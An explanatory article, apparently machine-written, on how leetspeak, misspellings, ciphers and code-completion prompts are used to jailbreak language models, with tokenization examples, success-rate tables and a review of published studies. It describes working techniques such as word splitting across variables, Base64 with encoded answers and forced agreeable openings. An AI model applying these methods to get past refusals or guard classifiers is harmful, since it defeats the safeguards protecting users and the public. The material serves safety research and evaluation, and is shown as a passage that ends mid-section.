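# Leetspeak, typo and code-generation jailbreaks: what they exploit and when they work

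## The three disguises and what makes a prompt difficult

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model answer a request that its safety training or guards should stop. Some jailbreaks invent a role for the model to play or a story that excuses the request. Others disguise the form of the request but keep its meaning recoverable. Three of these disguises are leetspeak (letters swapped for similar-looking digits or symbols), misspelling, and code, where the request is presented as a program to write, complete or run. All three take little effort and require no access to the model's internals. Their results are uneven, and oddly, the same disguise can work against a strong model but fail against a weak one.

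### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up languages, facts, spelling habits and programming as a result. Safety training comes later, as part of the post-training that turns the text predictor into an assistant. According to the system card (the technical report released with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, the AI company Anthropic pretrained the model on web text, other datasets and text from other models, then post-trained it towards the values in a written constitution. When tests turn up harmful answers, developers can correct the training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* gives the example of updating reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

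So refusal sits on top of abilities that the model already has. Anthropic's testers rely on this. They keep a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, and they used an early one for several of the Fable 5.1 tests of dangerous biological knowledge, because refusals would have dragged the scores down. (Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused.)

Many companies add a second layer of protection called a guard classifier, a separate model that reads the input, the output or both, and blocks harmful exchanges. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such guards as smaller AI systems that work alongside the model's own training to decline, and says that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model. An input guard reads only the request and an output guard reads only the answer, so each can miss a disguised meaning that is plain when the two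 are read together. For that reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then keeps checking the answer against it while the model writes.

Two products built on the same model can have different guards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A disguised request in either field could therefore fail on Fable and succeed on Mythos.

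### One harmless sentence, three ways

Take the sentence "how do I bake bread". In leetspeak it becomes "h0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d". With typos it might read "hwo do I bkae braed". As a function to complete, it could look like this:

```python
def bake_bread():
    """Return the steps for baking bread, in order."""
    steps = [
```

The code-generation prompt asks the model to complete a program, and the completed program contains the recipe. Any model that fills in the list in the function has therefore answered the question. Every word in the function is spelled correctly, so a reader doesn't need to decode anything.

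*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) sorts jailbreaks by the level of language they manipulate, which puts leetspeak and code far apart. Leetspeak is an orthographic technique, like Base64, an encoding that rewrites any text in an alphabet of 64 characters. Typos would belong in the same group. Code requests fall under "indirect task deflection", which hides one task inside another and so works on context and purpose. The border between the groups is not sharp, because an attacker can also split a sentence across several functions and ask the model to reassemble it, so that the code version needs decoding too.

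Leetspeak and typos do something to the model's input that a human reader never notices. A language model reads tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*, most tokenizers work like compressors: common words get a token to themselves, and rarer strings break into several. Before any of that happens, a splitting rule cuts the text into chunks, and no token can cross a cut. The rule for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) lays out branch by branch, keeps runs of letters together (with the space before them) and puts digits in separate runs of at most three. Applied to the bread sentence, it gives this:

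| Form | Text | Chunks under the GPT-4o rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | how do I bake bread | how / do / I / bake / bread |
| Typos | hwo do I bkae braed | hwo / do / I / bkae / braed |
| Leetspeak | h0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d | h / 0 / w / d / 0 / (space) / 1 / b / 4 / k / 3 / br / 34 / d |

Five chunks become fourteen, one of which is a stray space. Merging happens only inside chunks, as *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) points out, so GPT-4o needs at least three tokens for "br34d", however often the string appeared in training. *Peek2* (2026) lists Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 among the models that use a similar rule, which also separates letters from digits.

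The typo version keeps its five chunks, but a chunk may still split into several tokens if the tokenizer's vocabulary lacks the spelling. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) shows that "development" is a single token, while "develoment", with one letter missing, becomes three: "de", "vel" and "oment". In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token and "youneg" is two, "you" and "neg". A very common typo can remain a single token, and Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer built on web text probably has one for "teh".

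Nothing in the tokens links "br / 34 / d" to "bread", so the model has to learn the link from examples, for every variant. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts 19 distinct tokens across GPT-4's tokenizations of variants of "strawberry", even without capitals or leading spaces. Pretraining contains plenty of strange spelling, so a large model may learn many of these links, but its safety training may not cover them. Researchers call it mismatched generalization when a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. The other weakness is usually called competing objectives, where a prompt pits the model's tendency to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

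### Three things "difficult" can mean

People who test jailbreaks often say that a prompt is hard, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Reading difficulty is how hard it is to recover the plain request from its disguise. "How do I bake br3ad" is very easy to read, and "h0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d" is harder, partly because the "1" could be a letter or a number. Difficulty depends on the reader as much as on the text. ROT13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, is a puzzle for children, but none of the models tested in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode it, so the attack had no effect and the researchers left it out of their results. They also dropped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from their Base64 test because it could not read Base64.

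Task difficulty is how much knowledge and reasoning a correct answer needs. Explaining why a particular sourdough collapses at high altitude takes much more of both than explaining how to bake a basic loaf, and changing the spelling of the prompt doesn't make the chemistry easier.

Difficulty also depends on refusal firmness, which is how reliably the model refuses the same request in plain words. It is zero for the bread request and usually high for harmful requests, though it varies. Anthropic's testers sent Fable 5.1 harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the programming interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), 94.67% of responses did not help with the harm, compared with 99.53% on the company's own chat site. These figures slightly overstate refusal, because safe answers also count as harmless.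 Firmness also varies by topic. On the programming interface, Fable 5.1 scored lower than the earlier Claude Opus 5, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal substances.

Low firmness can make a jailbreak look effective when it has done nothing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. With no disguise and a single try, these prompts already "succeeded" 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. Many were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. A leetspeak version of that question would very likely get an answer too, but not because of the leetspeak.

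### What a successful attack needs

For a disguised request to do an attacker any good, the model has to understand it, comply with it, and produce an answer worth having. As probabilities:

P(useful harmful answer) = P(understood) × P(complies, given understood) × P(answer is useful, given compliance)

This is the ordinary chain rule, so it does not assume that the steps are independent. It does assume their order, so a model that has misread the request cannot count as complying with it. Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, judged responses in the same order, checking whether a response was unsafe only if the model had understood the jailbreak. The 2023 taxonomy supports including the last term, because it separates attacks that break the model's rules and achieve what the attacker wanted from those that break the rules but achieve something else.

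"Understood" has to mean that the model uses the plain meaning of the request while it composes its answer. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) describes small models that could often identify the meaning of a rewritten request when asked to, but wandered off topic when simply given the request. A refusal doesn't prove understanding either, since a model may refuse for reasons unrelated to the content. "Complies" is best taken to cover the whole system, so an answer that a guard blocks doesn't count as compliance. Usefulness can fall even when the model understands the request and the system complies, because writing or reasoning under a disguise may make the model less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax.

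The three kinds of difficulty correspond roughly to the three terms in the formula. Reading difficulty lowers the chance of understanding, and task difficulty lowers the chance of a useful answer. Refusal firmness relates to compliance, but it describes the plainly worded request, while the formula needs the compliance rate for the disguised version. The difference between those two rates is the attacker's gain from the disguise.

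To see why the terms are worth keeping apart, suppose someone sends the same 1,000 harmful requests, all in heavy leetspeak, to a weak model and a strong one.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests understood | 50 (5% of 1,000) | 960 (96% of 1,000) |
| Requests complied with | 40 (80% of 50) | 24 (2.5% of 960) |
| Useful harmful answers | 20 (50% of 40) | 20 (83% of 24) |
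| Overall | 2% | 2% |

The weak and strong models score as equally safe in the bottom row, but the weak model does so only because it can't read most of the requests. It usually complies with the ones it can read, whereas the strong model reads nearly all of them and refuses.

If the attacker switches to lighter leetspeak and the weak model's understanding rises to 60% while the other rates stay the same, its overall figure rises from 2% to 24% (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50). The strong model already understands almost everything, so even at 100% understanding its figure would be only about 2.1%. A more capable successor to the weak model would also have a higher overall figure if its developers improved its reading and left its safety training alone. In practice, developers tend to change both, so you can't predict from capability alone which way the overall figure will move.

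### What an attack success rate leaves out

Most studies report a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a rule that searches the response for set phrases such as "I can't help". Many studies instead count requests and score one as a success if any of several attempts works, which raises the rate. The rate reduces the whole chain to success or failure, so a rate of 2% could describe either model in the table. A developer who sees only that rate can't tell whether to work on refusal or worry that the next version will understand more of the disguised prompts.

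The comparison becomes more misleading if the judge looks only for refusals. Suppose that whenever one of the invented models fails to understand a prompt, it writes cheerful text about another subject. A judge that matches refusal phrases finds none and records a success. The weak model then scores 99% (950 misunderstandings plus 40 cases of compliance) and the strong one 6.4%, although each gave exactly 20 useful harmful answers. In real tests, the gap between a lax judge and a stricter one can be about this large. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks written in low-resource languages (those with little training text). The mean success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers by stricter instructions.

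Even a fairly good judge distorts low rates. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. Put in the 2% from the table, with a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The measured rate comes to 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are mistakes. The error rates can also change from one attack to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks which confuse the model produce more of the rambling answers that fool judges, and a disguise that is hard to read could plausibly do the same.

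A judge that counts only harmful answers avoids that mistake but can make the opposite one, because a model that cannot read the request then appears safe. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) therefore labels comprehension failure separately from harmful compliance, safe responses and responses too garbled to classify.

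## From filters to chatbots, up to 2023

People disguised text to get past machines long before chatbots existed. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of spammers, who misspell words to get past email filters while keeping them readable to the recipient. People living under internet censorship have used the same trick to communicate. Almost any change to a word will get it past the simplest kind of filter, a list of banned words. A list that contains "bread" doesn't match "br3ad" or "braed" unless someone has added those spellings too.

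### Misspellings that classifiers could not read

Toxicity classifiers learn from rated examples instead of a list, but early ones had much the same weakness. In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested misspellings on Perspective, a toxicity scorer that Google and its sister company Jigsaw had just launched (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*). "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, but only 17% when "stupid" was spelled "stuipd". The researchers altered nine sample phrases from the demonstration website by swapping or doubling a letter, putting a dot inside a word or spacing the letters out. The phrases had originally scored between 79% and 91%, and all of them fell to 20% or below. A misspelling that worked in one sentence tended to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them.

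Perspective responded to particular words far more than to a sentence's meaning. It still gave "It's not stupid and wrong" a toxicity score of 83%. Hosseini and colleagues tested only nine phrases, though, so their results demonstrate the weakness more than they measure it. They also noticed that random misspellings of the toxic words worked less well, so an attacker had to try a few. Google later updated the model. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested the newer version on their own benchmark and still found serious gaps in several categories of toxic language.

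Pruthi and colleagues measured the effect more systematically. They trained BERT, a language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative, then let a program change one letter per review. The program could swap, drop, add or mistype a letter, but only inside longer words, because people can usually read a word whose first and last letters are intact. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. With two changes it fell to 24.6%. These are worst-case figures, since the program kept trying edits until one flipped the answer. Human readers found that 48 out of 50 attacked reviews kept their original sentiment.

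An older type of model, which looked up whole words in a fixed vocabulary, had a smaller drop in its score, from 79.2% to 58.6%. It treats most misspellings as the same "unknown word", so an attacker has few distinct inputs to try. BERT reads pieces of words, as today's chat models do, and each misspelling produces a different sequence of pieces, so the attacker has many more chances to find one that the model gets wrong.

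Training BERT further on misspelled reviews barely helped. The better of two such methods raised accuracy under attack to only 47.0%, because the model didn't generalise to attacks on new words. Hosseini and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could train a classifier on all variants of every word. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how other researchers changed the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) to account for possible misspellings. Pruthi and colleagues got their best results by adding a small separate model that predicted the intended word before the text reached BERT. When it couldn't predict the word, it substituted a neutral one such as "a", and accuracy under attack recovered to 75.0%.

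*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested disguises that people can barely see or can't see at all: invisible characters, characters that look almost identical to ordinary letters, and control codes that reorder or delete text on the screen. The researchers made up to five such changes to each of 250 toxic sentences and ran them through IBM's toxicity classifier. Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced its performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the tokenizer discards them. As a defence, the researchers turned the text into a picture and read it back with character recognition, so that the model received what a person would see. On a translation model, this stopped all the attacks except some of the look-alikes, but lowered the model's normal translation score by 6.2%.

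### When the machine can read the disguise

All of these disguises worked because the machine couldn't read them. A spammer only needs the filter to let a message through by mistake, but someone attacking a chat model wants an answer, so the model has to be able to read the request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) make the same distinction in *Jailbroken* between earlier attacks on language systems, which tried to cause errors, and jailbreaks, which try to bring out abilities that the developer meant to restrict. Better reading makes a toxicity classifier harder to fool, but it can make a chat model easier to attack unless refusal improves too.

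The best way to disguise a prompt from a chat model's filter is to change it enough that the filter misses it but the model can still interpret it. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, found this easy to do with ChatGPT in February 2023. They misspelled terms that triggered OpenAI's content filters, or replaced them with synonyms, and ChatGPT could correct the typos by itself in its answer.

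The researchers tested 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake enthusiasm for products. An attack succeeded if it triggered neither the input filter nor the output filter and the model gave a useful reply. Typos and synonyms succeeded in all 25, but 13 of those scenarios also got through with no disguise, including every scam and every product promotion, which OpenAI may not have classed as malicious. The disguise could make a difference only in the other 12, and it worked in all of them. The researchers counted filters and trained refusals together, so it isn't clear which of the two the typos defeated.

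Kang and colleagues also borrowed a method from computer security, in which an attacker cuts a request into pieces, stores them as variables and has the model reassemble them. This is possible because a chat model that follows instructions well can do some of what programs do, such as storing text under a name and joining pieces of text. A filter that blocks the phrase "bake bread" finds no match when "bake" and "bread" arrive separately. Splitting worked in 11 of the 12 scenarios that the defences had blocked. In one case the filters caught typos alone and splitting alone, but missed a prompt that combined them. OpenAI patched many of the specific prompts after the researchers reported them, though modified versions still worked.

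Kang and colleagues argue from this that input filters have a basic limit. In general, the only way to find out what a sufficiently complex program will do is to run it, so if prompts can behave like programs, a filter can't always determine what a prompt will turn into without running the model. The argument from computability theory proves less than it seems to, since it concerns programs of unlimited complexity and these prompts only join a few strings. But in practice, any filter much simpler than the model behind it still has this limit.

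The answers also became more convincing as models improved. In the same study, text from ChatGPT averaged 4.42 for convincingness, compared with 1.66 for text from the original GPT-3. A more capable model could correct the attacker's typos and then write a better scam.

### Program prompts in the first surveys

By the spring of 2023, users were trading jailbreaks on public websites. For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 of them and sorted them into ten patterns. They combined each jailbreak with 40 questions, five from each of eight areas that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and sent every combination five times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They checked the answers to these 31,200 queries by hand. Almost all the jailbreaks (97%) involved some kind of pretending.

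Prompts that asked ChatGPT to execute a program, or to guess its output, were the least effective pattern. They succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 93.5% for prompts that simulated a jailbreak. The main reason was that ChatGPT sometimes explained the code instead of answering the question hidden in it. So at least part of the gap arose because ChatGPT misunderstood the prompts rather than because it refused more firmly.

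Both percentages are too high because they include two areas, out of eight, where OpenAI enforced no restrictions and every attempt counted as a success: political campaigning and high-risk government decisions. Without those areas, the rates are 58.7% and 91.3%. The denominators also imply that each pattern contained only two prompts. On every question about illegal activities, one of the program prompts worked in all five attempts, while the other worked in between zero and four. With so few prompts, it is hard to tell whether a low success rate is due to the pattern or to one weak prompt, and the result is weak evidence about the purpose-built code attacks that came later.

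The comparison between models is based on far more data. Jailbreaks succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo in all six restricted areas. For harmful content such as harassment, the success rate was 73% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4. On this evidence, the more capable model was also safer, but the prompts were mostly role play, which a weak model can follow well.

Rao and colleagues, whose taxonomy labelled leetspeak and Base64 "orthographic", put ROT13, missing vowels and split-up words in the same class. They tested their categories by running 3,700 prompts through several models that had been given ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising. Orthographic attacks were the second most successful kind, after prompts that set up an imaginary situation. An attack counted as successful if the model abandoned its assigned task, which is much easier to achieve than a harmful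 answer. When people checked a sample, OPT, an older and weaker open model, had gone off task in 58% of cases but had done what the attacker wanted in only 11%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 34% and 18%.

### Two explanations for failed refusals

None of this work explained why a model that refuses a plain request would answer the same request when it is disguised. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes in July 2023, and most later work on the subject uses their terms for these causes.

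The first is competing objectives, the clash between following instructions and refusing. For example, a prompt may tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. A refusal would be very unlikely in a text that starts this way, so the model's pretraining pushes it to carry on.

To test this, the researchers first changed only the prompt's opening phrase. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests with an eager opening and 2 with "Hello!" They also tried rules that banned apologies and common refusal words, and GPT-4 answered 8 of the requests. When they reversed the rules to encourage apologies, it answered none. The extra text alone therefore did not explain the effect, and the content of the instruction mattered.

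The second cause is mismatched generalization, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, a model may learn from the web to follow instructions in Base64 without seeing a harmful Base64 request paired with a refusal. Wei and colleagues put leetspeak, ROT13, Morse code and split-up words in this category. The category also includes undisguised requests, such as those that ask for the answer in an unusual format.

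The two causes are easy to combine in one prompt, and the strongest attacks in the study did so.

### Leetspeak and Base64 on three models

In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's safety testing, so the developers already knew about requests like these. The researchers read every response and marked it as a harmful answer on the topic, a refusal or unclear. "Unclear" included responses that showed the model hadn't understood. They also sent one harmless question in each disguise to see whether the model could still answer it.

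The table converts some of their results to counts. Each cell gives harmful answers / refusals / unclear responses, and an asterisk means the model got the harmless question wrong.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1 / 30 / 1 | 0 / 32 / 0 | 1 / 31 / 0 |
| Leetspeak | 3 / 27 / 2 | 0 / 32 / 0 | 2 / 29 / 1 |
| Base64, answer also in Base64 | 11 / 21 / 0 | 12 / 18 / 2* | 1 / 2 / 29* |
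| Base64, ordinary answer | 3 / 28 / 1 | 0 / 31 / 1 | 0 / 17 / 15* |
| ROT13 | 5 / 7 / 20 | 1 / 2 / 29* | 2 / 6 / 24* |
| Sensitive words split across variables | 11 / 12 / 9 | 19 / 8 / 5 | 3 / 17 / 12 |

Leetspeak hardly worked. Compared with plain requests, it drew two more harmful answers from GPT-4, one more from GPT-3.5 Turbo and no more from Claude. With 32 requests, a difference of that size could easily be chance. On GPT-4, the 95% interval (Wilson's method) for the rate of harmful answers runs from about 3% to 24% for leetspeak and from about 1% to 16% for plain requests. All three models answered the harmless question in leetspeak, so they could read at least some of it, and they refused nearly all the harmful requests. Their safety training seems to have carried over to this spelling. This may be because leetspeak leaves most of the letters in place, but the experiment didn't test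 that.

Base64 worked much better, but only when GPT-4 also had to answer in Base64. It then gave 11 harmful answers. When it could answer normally, it gave 3, the same as for leetspeak. In one of the published refusals, GPT-4 first wrote out the decoded request in plain English and then declined it. Wei and colleagues infer that the partly decoded text helps to trigger the refusal, and an encoded answer leaves that text out. So GPT-4's safety training coped fairly well with Base64 requests as long as the model answered in ordinary English.

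GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only one harmful answer to the same attack, but 29 of its responses were unclear because it couldn't follow instructions in Base64. It failed the harmless question too, and when the researchers sent it an encoded request with no explanation, all 32 responses were unclear. GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding, which made it vulnerable to the attack. Splitting words across variables produced a milder version of this pattern, with 3 harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11 from GPT-4. ROT13 was still too hard for all three models to follow reliably. One model answered a ROT13 question about unlicensed guns with helpful advice about unlicensed fonts, which was counted as an unclear response.

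GPT-3.5 Turbo was not safer overall. A popular role-play prompt got harmful answers from it on 31 of the 32 requests, compared with 24 on GPT-4 and none on Claude. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude specifically against role play, and under that prompt Claude refused even the harmless question. But an attack that combined Base64 with an agreeable opening, a ban on refusal words and some constraints on style still succeeded against Claude on 27 of the 32 requests. For every request on every model, at least one of the attacks worked. Counting this way favors the attacker, but it is realistic if the attacker can keep trying.

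Wei and colleagues then ran the three best attacks on 317 further requests that GPT-4 had written and that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The best combination succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. The researchers did not test leetspeak or simple Base64 on this larger set.

The explanations are harder to confirm. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't publish their safety training data, so outsiders couldn't check whether it contained Base64. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of ability, because the two models also differed in safety training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The harmless question is also a rough check, since Claude got it wrong in Base64 but gave 12 harmful answers in the same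 encoding. The researchers recorded whether an answer was harmful and on topic, but not whether it was correct, so their figures don't measure how useful the answers were.

### The case for equally capable safeguards

From these results, Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves. For competing objectives, they point to the way OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In simplified form, that training maximises

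reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

where the reward reflects human preferences, including the preference for refusing harmful requests, and β and γ set the weight of the other terms. Even during safety training, then, the model gives up some safety to stay close to what it was before. A bigger model with the same objective makes the same kind of trade.

Scale could make mismatched generalization worse. Each new ability gives users another way to phrase a harmful request, which safety training then has to cover. Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might be able to follow the ROT13 instructions that GPT-4 usually garbled, and cipher studies soon examined how models that were better at reading ciphers would respond.

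They conclude that models may need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A safety mechanism that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request or answer written in it. Human reviewers also have difficulty reading Base64.

Base64 is a weak example for this argument, because a simple filter could decode it with a line or two of code before checking the text, much as Pruthi and colleagues corrected spelling before passing the text to BERT. The argument is stronger for disguises that nobody has listed in advance. When the researchers asked the models to obscure a request in a way that they could later undo, Claude sometimes chose Base64 without any hint, and GPT-4 once came up with leetspeak in Spanish. A fixed set of decoders can't cover every disguise a model might invent, so the guard would need abilities similar to the model's.

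A safeguard that matches the model's abilities may not be enough. GPT-4 could interpret the attacks it received but still answered many of them. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether jailbreaks had worked on other models, and found that the jailbreaks occasionally worked on the judge too.

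## Leetspeak and ciphers, 2023–2025

Wei and colleagues had found that leetspeak hardly worked as an attack, although all three of their models could read it. Over the next two years, other researchers tried many more ciphers on more models. Several recorded both how well a model could read each cipher and how often it gave a harmful answer, so their results can be used to distinguish failures to read a request from refusals to answer it.

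### How a model reads leetspeak

A model that receives "br34d" in pieces has to join them and work out that the "3" is an "e" and the "4" is an "a".

Models are good at joining characters into words. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tested models on ordinary text split into single characters, although they had been trained on larger pieces. In their early layers, the models combined each word's characters into an internal representation of the whole word, which their later reasoning depended on. All the letters were correct, though, so the experiment doesn't show how a model turns a "4" into an "a".

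A model can use memory or context to recognise leetspeak. Gamers and hackers were writing it long before chatbots existed, so pretraining text contains plenty of it. Memory matters most for models that look up whole words. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a study of how to evade hate-speech detectors, noted that such models can't recognise leetspeak at all unless it appears in their training data. This dependence partly persists in newer models. Altıntaş and colleagues found that one changed character does more damage when a tokenizer stores whole words than when it uses smaller pieces.

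Context helps a model read spellings it hasn't memorised. A "1" can stand for "i" or "l", but usually only one of them makes a word that fits the sentence. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much models rely on context by encoding harmless sentences and strings of random characters in ten ciphers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded the random strings less often than the sentences, with an average drop of 22.75%. The models were partly guessing at a sensible English sentence instead of just applying the cipher's rule.

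Base64 gives a model much less to guess from. It rewrites every three characters as four new ones, so the code for a letter depends on its neighbours and its position. The word "bread" becomes "YnJlYWQ=", but adding a space before it produces "IGJyZWFk". A model therefore has to learn several unrelated codes for the same word. An invented alphabet has a simpler rule, since each letter always becomes the same symbol, but no model has seen it before. The model has to learn the key from the prompt and apply it letter by letter.

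### Which disguises models can decode

*Jailbreaking Proprietary Large Language Models using Word Substitution Cipher* (Handa, Chirmule and colleagues, February 2024), the first version of the same study, tested GPT-4 on thirty harmless sentences in various ciphers. GPT-4 did best with Base64 and word substitution, followed by ROT13. Word substitution swaps some words for others and supplies a key. "How do I bake bread" might become "how do I paint rivers", with a note that "paint" means "bake" and "rivers" means "bread". The sentence keeps its structure, and the model only has to look up two words.

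The revised study sent 50 harmful requests to four newer models. The prompts also included a priming sentence to nudge the model towards a full answer. Each table cell gives the percentage of requests that the model decoded, then the percentage of responses that GPT-4o mini, as judge, labelled unsafe. The disguises are listed from most to least readable on average.

| Disguise | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
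| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (priming sentence only) | – / 0 | – / 8 | – / 48 | – / 66 |
| Word substitution | 98 / 40 | 92 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 90 / 88 |
| Base64 | 100 / 10 | 86 / 46 | 78 / 44 | 0 / 16 |
| Leetspeak | 92 / 24 | 92 / 48 | 72 / 44 | 6 / 72 |
| Letters of each word reversed | 94 / 40 | 8 / 66 | 14 / 32 | 2 / 32 |
| ROT13 | 98 / 24 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 6 |
| Upside-down letters | 72 / 30 | 2 / 22 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
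| Letters as grid coordinates | 42 / 36 | 0 / 10 | 2 / 8 | 0 / 14 |
| Neighbouring keyboard keys | 6 / 16 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 24 |

Surprisingly, larger models decode Base64 as well as leetspeak. Base64 is harder in principle, but it is common in web pages and program files, and these models have evidently learned it. Only weaker models decode leetspeak more easily. Llama 3.1 8B decoded three of the 50 leetspeak requests and none in Base64, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had shown the same pattern in Wei and colleagues' tests.

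The order also depends on the model. GPT-4o decoded nearly every request in ROT13, which none of the other models could decode at all. Reversed words and upside-down letters are easy for people to read, but only GPT-4o read them reliably.

Some of the unsafe rates are higher than the decoding rates. Gemini, for example, decoded 8% of the reversed requests but gave unsafe responses to 66%. When the researchers read some of the responses, they found that models often decoded part of a sentence and inferred the rest. A priming sentence can also hint at the topic, and a lenient judge would widen the gap. So a low decoding rate doesn't prove that the model failed to understand what the request was about.

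### Ciphers that only the stronger model could use

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) had already compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with the stronger GPT-4 on several ciphers. Their method, CipherChat, tells the model it is a cipher expert, explains the cipher and shows a few encoded examples of unsafe answers. They tested it with requests from 11 areas, in English and Chinese. People checked 50 responses per cipher for relevance to the request, and GPT-4 judged whether responses were unsafe.

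These are the results for English requests about crime. Each cell gives the percentage of relevant responses, then the percentage of unsafe ones. A dash means the researchers gave no unsafe rate because the model hardly ever responded sensibly.

| Form of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain English, with unsafe examples | 100 / 3.5 | 100 / 1.0 |
| ASCII (letters as standard number codes) | 48 / 37.2 | 100 / 68.3 |
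| Caesar (shifted alphabet) | 0 / – | 94 / 73.4 |
| Morse code | 0 / – | 86 / 55.3 |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0 / – | 24 / – |

GPT-4 was far more exposed than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But in ASCII, the one cipher that both models could use, GPT-4 gave about twice as many unsafe responses and also about twice as many relevant ones. That is roughly 78 unsafe responses per 100 relevant ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68 for GPT-4, though these ratios are only approximate because the unsafe and relevant rates come from different samples. GPT-4's better ability to read the cipher could therefore account for the whole difference between the models, without any weakness in its refusals.

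Yuan and colleagues also invented two ciphers, one using a random alphabet and the other random swaps of Chinese characters. Neither worked, even with more than ten examples. They concluded that a model's ability to use a letter-level cipher depends on the cipher appearing in its pretraining data.

That limit didn't last long. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models random alphabets through a long series of translated passages, then sent a request in the new alphabet. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, so the attacker can always translate the answer back. By January 2025, *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* showed Llama 3.1 405B holding whole conversations in a cipher without writing out the decoded text.

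### What happens as the disguise gets harder

The bijection study is especially useful because it varied the strength of the disguise, replacing some or all of the letters and using shorter or longer replacements. With few letters changed, the smaller models understood the requests and refused many of them. As more letters changed, refusals fell to zero and the attack's success rate rose. Then the models began producing repetitive or meaningless text, and the success rate fell to zero too.

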